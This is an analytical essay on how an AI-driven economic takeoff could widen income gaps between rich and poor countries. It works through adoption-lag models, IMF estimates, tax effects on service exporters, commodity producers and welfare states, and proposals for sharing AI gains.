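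Gideon Rachman wrote *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November. The meeting achieved nothing significant, but he found it chilling. Smaller countries are already dangerously dependent on the great powers, and he expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. Their dependence makes a coalition more useful but also harder to form, because every possible member has something to lose.

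Some countries are joining both sides instead. According to RUSI, Kazakhstan has signed up to both Washington's Pax Silica and WAICO, a Chinese AI initiative, because it needs technology from both powers. This is sensible for Kazakhstan, but a coalition could hardly count on the country in a dispute with either power.

A coalition could compensate members for financial losses. A complete ban on servicing in China would cost ASML revenue equal to about 0.03 percent of the EU's annual output, which the other members could easily cover. But they could not replace the American troops in South Korea or the American weapons Taiwan relies on.

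## Would the economic gains reach other countries?

A country with nothing to withhold could still gain from a takeoff if AI made its farms, clinics and factories more productive. Useful technology usually spreads eventually, but this can take a very long time. In 1800, income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's. Today it is about a twenty-fifth, even though railways, electricity and computers all reached Mali. The figure for 1800 is a rough guess from estimates for West Africa, but the gap has clearly widened.

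### When a machine becomes cheaper than a worker

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, estimates how much poorer countries could lose if they adopt AI later than the leading economies. He wrote it for Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder. He treats an economy as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving trucks or filing taxes. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once they are cheaper for the same amount of work. If machines do a share f of the tasks, output is

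Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

Here K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A is how productive each worker is. The machines are spread across their share of the tasks and the workers across the rest. Because the two parts multiply, extra machines cannot fully make up for a shortage of workers. When people do half the tasks, doubling the machines raises output by only 41 percent. When people do a tenth, it raises output by 87 percent. If machines did everything, doubling them would double output, and the economy could grow as fast as it could build more machines.

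Poorer countries automate later in this model because their labour is cheaper. Say a machine can do a task for $16, which is also what the work costs in a rich country, while workers in a poor country do it for $1. If the machine's cost halves every year, it takes four years to fall to $1. If it halves every three months, it takes one year. In general,

D = h × log₂(R)

where D is the lag in years, h is the time in which machine costs halve, and R is how many times less favourable the poorer country's ratio of machine cost to labour cost is.

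R is usually much smaller than the wage gap. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle does, but may also complete fewer accounts in a year. But expensive loans, tariffs and power cuts can make machines cost more to run in Malawi. Latham-Proença assumes a lag of ten years, which is what the formula gives if R is 10 and machine costs halve every three years.

He also checks this against a historical study of 25 technologies in 139 countries. Slow adopters got the internet about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. Countries outside the West also used new technologies less than half as intensively as Western countries did. Over two centuries, technologies began to arrive faster, but the gap in how intensively countries used them grew. This helps explain how Mali could get the inventions and still fall further behind.

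### A shorter delay can leave a wider gap

Once poorer countries have received the full boost from AI, the cost of their delay is

income without the delay ÷ income with it = e^(B × D)

B is the amount AI adds to yearly growth by the end of the takeoff. In Latham-Proença's central case, growth in the leading economies rises from 2 to 18 percent a year over 15 years, so B is 0.16. With a ten-year lag, the ratio is e^(0.16 × 10), or about 4.95.

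He applies this to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is $4,200. On his settings, that income would reach about $22,000 after 25 years, compared with a little under $8,000 without any boost from AI and about $108,000 with no lag. Average income would therefore be only a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. The income gap between Mali and Britain took two centuries to widen by a similar factor.

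A faster takeoff shortens the lag, because machines get cheap sooner, but it can still widen the income gap. If AI adds 10 percentage points to growth and the lag is four years, the ratio is e^0.4, or 1.5. If machine costs fall four times as fast, the lag shrinks to one year. The ratio would then fall to 1.1 if AI still added only 10 points to growth. But if AI adds 70 points, the ratio rises to e^0.7, or 2, because the leader's income roughly doubles during the one-year lag.

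The result depends heavily on how much growth AI brings:

| Assumption | Boost to yearly growth | Lag | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 16 points | 10 years | 4.95 |
| Shorter lag | 16 points | 5 years | 2.2 |
| Machines take over three-quarters of the tasks people now do | 10 points | 10 years | 2.7 |
| Machines take over half of those tasks | 6 points | 10 years | 1.8 |
| Full automation brings only 10 percent growth | 8 points | 10 years | 2.2 |

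The 18 percent comes from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which households eventually invest 56 percent of the economy's output. Latham-Proença uses it as a benchmark and says it is not his forecast. Other models with similar assumptions produce much less growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled a world in which AI agents can fully replace human workers and found average growth of 4 to 6 percent a year until 2045. At 5 percent, a ten-year lag would cost poorer countries about a quarter of their potential income instead of four-fifths.

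Latham-Proença leaves out trade, foreign investment and the ownership of AI. He also assumes that every country eventually gets the full boost, and Mali's history is a good reason to doubt that. A country with unreliable electricity or a civil war might never automate as much as Denmark, and then the gap would keep growing. The gap could close if later growth came mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free, rather than from machines, whose owners want to be paid.

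### Smaller estimates from the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and advises them on economic policy, has published much lower estimates. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start from earlier estimates that AI might raise British productivity by 1.3 to 3.4 percent over ten years. They then scale those gains for other countries and regions by multiplying three things:

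- exposure, the share of workers in jobs that AI can affect, which is about 60 percent in rich countries and 26 percent in poor ones
- preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation
- access to chips, data and AI systems, which they assume is unrestricted in the main scenario

They put the results into a model of the world economy and get these increases in output after ten years:

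| Region | If AI raises productivity a lot | If AI raises it a little |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other rich countries outside the EU | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

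The United States gains twice as much as the low-income countries, but after ten years it is only about 2.6 percent further ahead. This is far smaller than Latham-Proença's factor of five, mainly because the scaled estimates have AI adding at most 4.3 percent to American productivity in a decade. These estimates are reasonable for AI as an ordinary technology, but we can learn little from them about a takeoff. They are also based on how exposed people's jobs are to AI, which could understate the gains from robots.

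In another scenario, export restrictions halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. Their output gains fall by about one percentage point, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of the low-income countries. If every poorer country were as prepared as the best-prepared country in its group, the gap would narrow but not close.

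The IMF has also studied a scenario closer to a takeoff. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which about 50 economists and AI experts assumed that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. They compared slow and fast adoption over five years, and in both cases expected poorer countries to grow faster than before but gain less than rich ones. These are informed opinions about what might happen, and the exercise did not estimate how large the effects would be.

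*The Next Great Divergence*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), warns that AI could start another era of growing inequality between countries, like the one that followed the Industrial Revolution. Nearly 70 percent of AI users live in developing countries, but in many low-income countries only about 5 percent of people use AI. UNDP also cites a finding of "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800, which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold gap between Britain and Mali. In both accounts, the large gaps came afterwards.

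In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) fear that AI could reverse what developing countries have gained from half a century of world trade. They expect it to reduce the need for labour and raw materials, which many of these countries sell, and to concentrate profits in a few companies in rich countries. The warnings are less independent than they look, because Latham-Proença's 18 percent figure also comes from Korinek's work, and Korinek leads the university programme that co-organised the IMF exercise.

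### Who would keep the money

A Polish factory could use AI very well while most of the gains went to AI developers in California. Davidson, writing for Forethought, hopes that the many factories and skilled workers outside the United States, along with competition between developers, will prevent this. He adds that companies selling general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small part of the value their customers get from those technologies.

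His argument depends on both the competition and the foreign factories lasting. Suppose AI companies keep 20 percent of the value, and three-quarters of the rest arises outside the United States, which produces a quarter of world output. Other countries then get 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. If the AI companies face little competition and keep 70 percent, other countries get 22.5 percent. If automated American factories also replace foreign ones, so that only 40 percent of the remaining value arises abroad, other countries get 12 percent.

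A takeoff makes the lower figures more likely. It could leave one or two developers far ahead of the rest, and it would reduce the value of human know-how because AI would supply more of it. Factories would keep their value longer. But even 60 percent would go mostly to countries that already have plenty of factories and skilled workers, such as Germany, Japan and China. Senegal would get little of it directly, though a Senegalese farmer would gain if competition between manufacturers made a good water pump cheaper.

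Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, an opinion article about Latin America and other middle powers, warns that these countries may host data centres and label data for low pay while imported software drives out local firms. It gives no figures, but the concern about data centres seems right, because they need few staff once they are running. A country that hosts them without taxing them or getting AI in return would earn little.

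Whether a government can tax the gains depends on where the customer is. For example, a company in Manila might earn $100 for answering an American bank's calls, of which the Philippine government collects $15 in taxes on wages and profits. If the bank switches to an AI service from California that costs $20, the Philippines loses the whole $100, including the $15 in tax, and the US government can tax the $80 that the bank saves. If a Philippine bank replaces its own $100 call centre with the same service, the staff still lose their jobs, but only $20 leaves the country, and the Philippine government can tax the $80 saving as profit.

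Barhoumi and colleagues expect the loss of tax revenue from wages to hurt most in countries that use AI services without producing them. Higher company taxes would only partly replace the money, since companies can move their profits. Barhoumi and colleagues advise governments to tax exceptional profits and people's income from capital, and to avoid crude taxes on robots. This is good advice for a country whose residents own the profitable companies, but the recommended taxes would raise much less where the owners live abroad.

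Debt could become a problem even earlier. If investors expected fast growth, they could push up interest rates around the world years before a poorer country saw any benefit. A government that owes 60 percent of its country's annual output would eventually pay an extra 1.2 percent of output a year if its interest rate rose by two percentage points. Barhoumi and colleagues saw little sign in interest rates that markets expected extremely fast growth soon.

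### A country that sells services

The Philippines and India sell office work to richer countries, and their low wages protect that work for a while. An American bank has no reason to replace Filipino staff with AI until the AI costs less. But AI prices can fall very quickly. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some frontier models has dropped by more than 99 percent. That is more than six halvings, and four are enough to erase a sixteenfold cost advantage.

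A foreign bank can replace its Philippine call centre with AI even if the Philippines has no robots and its power grid has not improved. The country could therefore lose these exports long before its own farms and building sites are automated. Latham-Proença's single lag delays the gains but leaves out trade losses.

AI might bring these countries more work at first. Satellite navigation let people drive taxis without knowing the city, so more people could do the job, though often for less money. Similarly, AI could help someone in Manila handle a complicated insurance claim that an American company now gives to an experienced employee in the United States. The extra business could last years if AI improves slowly, but perhaps only months in a takeoff.

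India and the Philippines have almost the same preparedness scores (0.49 and 0.50), compared with 0.77 for the United States. India's advantage is its size. Programmers who lose American customers could build services for Indian hospitals and shops, and AI companies have more reason to care about the Indian market. The Philippines relies heavily on money sent home by Filipinos working abroad, and Barhoumi and colleagues expect fewer people to move to rich countries for work if demand for labour there falls.

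Countries that hoped to grow by exporting cheap manufactured goods face a similar problem. Once a robot can sew a shirt for less than a Bangladeshi worker can, a clothing company may prefer a factory that is closer to its customers and has reliable electricity. South Korea and China used factory wages and export earnings to build up their own industries, but Ethiopia might never get the chance to do the same.

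### A country that sells raw materials

Chile sells copper, and a takeoff could raise or lower demand for it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect new technology to use fewer resources, while Barhoumi and colleagues expect AI infrastructure to need more energy and critical raw materials. Both can be right. If the world builds ten times as many machines and each needs half as much copper, demand rises fivefold, but if a substitute replaces 95 percent of the copper in each of those machines, demand falls by half.

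A copper boom in Chile would probably come late, because a takeoff confined to software would need fairly little new copper. But Chile's government can keep taxing the mines, since they cannot move abroad. Chile also has the highest preparedness score among the emerging economies in its group, at 0.59. A government with weaker institutions could spend the money badly or let foreign mining companies keep most of it. The mines would employ fewer people as they automated, so ordinary citizens would benefit only if the government spent its revenue on them.

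### A rich welfare state

Denmark scores 0.78 for preparedness, slightly above the United States, and its high wages give firms a strong reason to automate early. It would have little trouble adopting AI, but it would have difficulty paying for a welfare state that depends on taxing work.

A hypothetical economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes wages at 40 percent and profits at 20 percent, so it collects 32. AI then raises output to 120 but cuts wages to 36, leaving 84 in profits. If all the profit stays in the country, tax revenue falls only slightly, to 31.2. If 34 of that goes to foreign AI companies, revenue drops to 24.4, and the government has more unemployed people to support.

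A rich state can respond by raising taxes on profits and on income from capital. Its pension funds may already own shares in the American companies that make the profits. Barhoumi and colleagues also recommend making welfare payments less dependent on having had a job, since insurance funded by wages works badly when fewer people earn them. The Danish system of retraining and generous temporary benefits, which Leicht recommends to other countries, would need this change too if many workers could not find another job.

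### Would anyone share the gains?

In Latham-Proença's central case, the leading economies are about 23 times as large after 25 years. The United States and China together produce roughly $50 trillion a year now, so 1 percent of their output would be about $11 trillion a year after that growth. They could give that much away with little loss to themselves. Divided among the 5.4 billion people in his calculation, it would come to $2,100 each a year, or half of what they earn today.

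Countries that build frontier AI might still not share the gains. Most rich countries have never met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Congress could cancel a transfer to Kenya in any year's budget, and Kenyans cannot vote in American elections. Donors would have some selfish reasons to pay, such as keeping foreign customers and preventing unrest, but these would weaken if automated economies needed fewer of those customers.

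Helping countries adopt AI sooner could be worth more than giving them money. In the same model, cutting the lag from ten years to nine raises average income after 25 years by about 17 percent, or roughly $3,800 a person. A country would have to reduce its cost disadvantage from tenfold to eightfold to achieve this, for example through cheaper loans, lower tariffs on machinery and steadier electricity. A power station also keeps working if the donor stops giving. And companies that sell machines have a reason to help new customers buy them, unless machines are so scarce that richer buyers take them all.

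Davidson suggests that middle powers buy shares in AI companies in return for access. These shares would also pay dividends. A government that paid $10 billion for 1 percent of a company would receive $5 billion a year if the company later paid out $500 billion a year. That is more than $800 per person in Denmark but about $30 per person in Bangladesh, which would also find it much harder to raise the $10 billion. Poorer countries would probably need a shared fund, and someone would have to donate the money or shares.

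Dividends are safer than aid because American savers own the same shares, and a company cannot easily pay them without also paying foreign shareholders. Washington could still freeze a foreign shareholder's dividends, as Western governments froze Russia's foreign reserves in 2022. If investors expect a takeoff, they may also have pushed up share prices already, which leaves less profit for governments that buy late.

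An international tax agreement could bring some of the gains to countries that own no shares in AI companies. Barhoumi and colleagues want governments to cooperate on taxing profits that companies can easily move between countries. One version would let each country tax AI profits earned from its own customers. The United States would lose revenue, so it would have little reason to agree unless other countries could collect the tax anyway. India or the EU might be able to do that by taxing purchases of AI. A small country could do the same, but its own firms would probably pay much of the tax through higher prices.

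A guarantee of computing time is least reliable when a country most needs it. If a developer has promised Kenya computing time at $1 an hour and American customers start offering $10, the developer forgoes $9 on every hour it sells to Kenya. Chips inside Kenya, owned by Kenyans and running an open-weight model, would be much harder to take away, but they would need a steady supply of electricity and would gradually fall behind newer chips.

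UNDP wants countries to cooperate on open models so that AI becomes a shared public good, according to the Daily Tribune's *UNDP: AI may widen inequality* (2026). Sharing open models requires the least trust, because people keep the models they have downloaded even if the releases stop. Cerutti and colleagues cite M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that let people send and save money by mobile phone without a bank branch, as proof that a poorer country can sometimes skip a stage of development. A good open model might similarly help a rural clinic that has no specialist. It would help a factory much less, because the factory would still need robots, electricity and a loan to pay for them.
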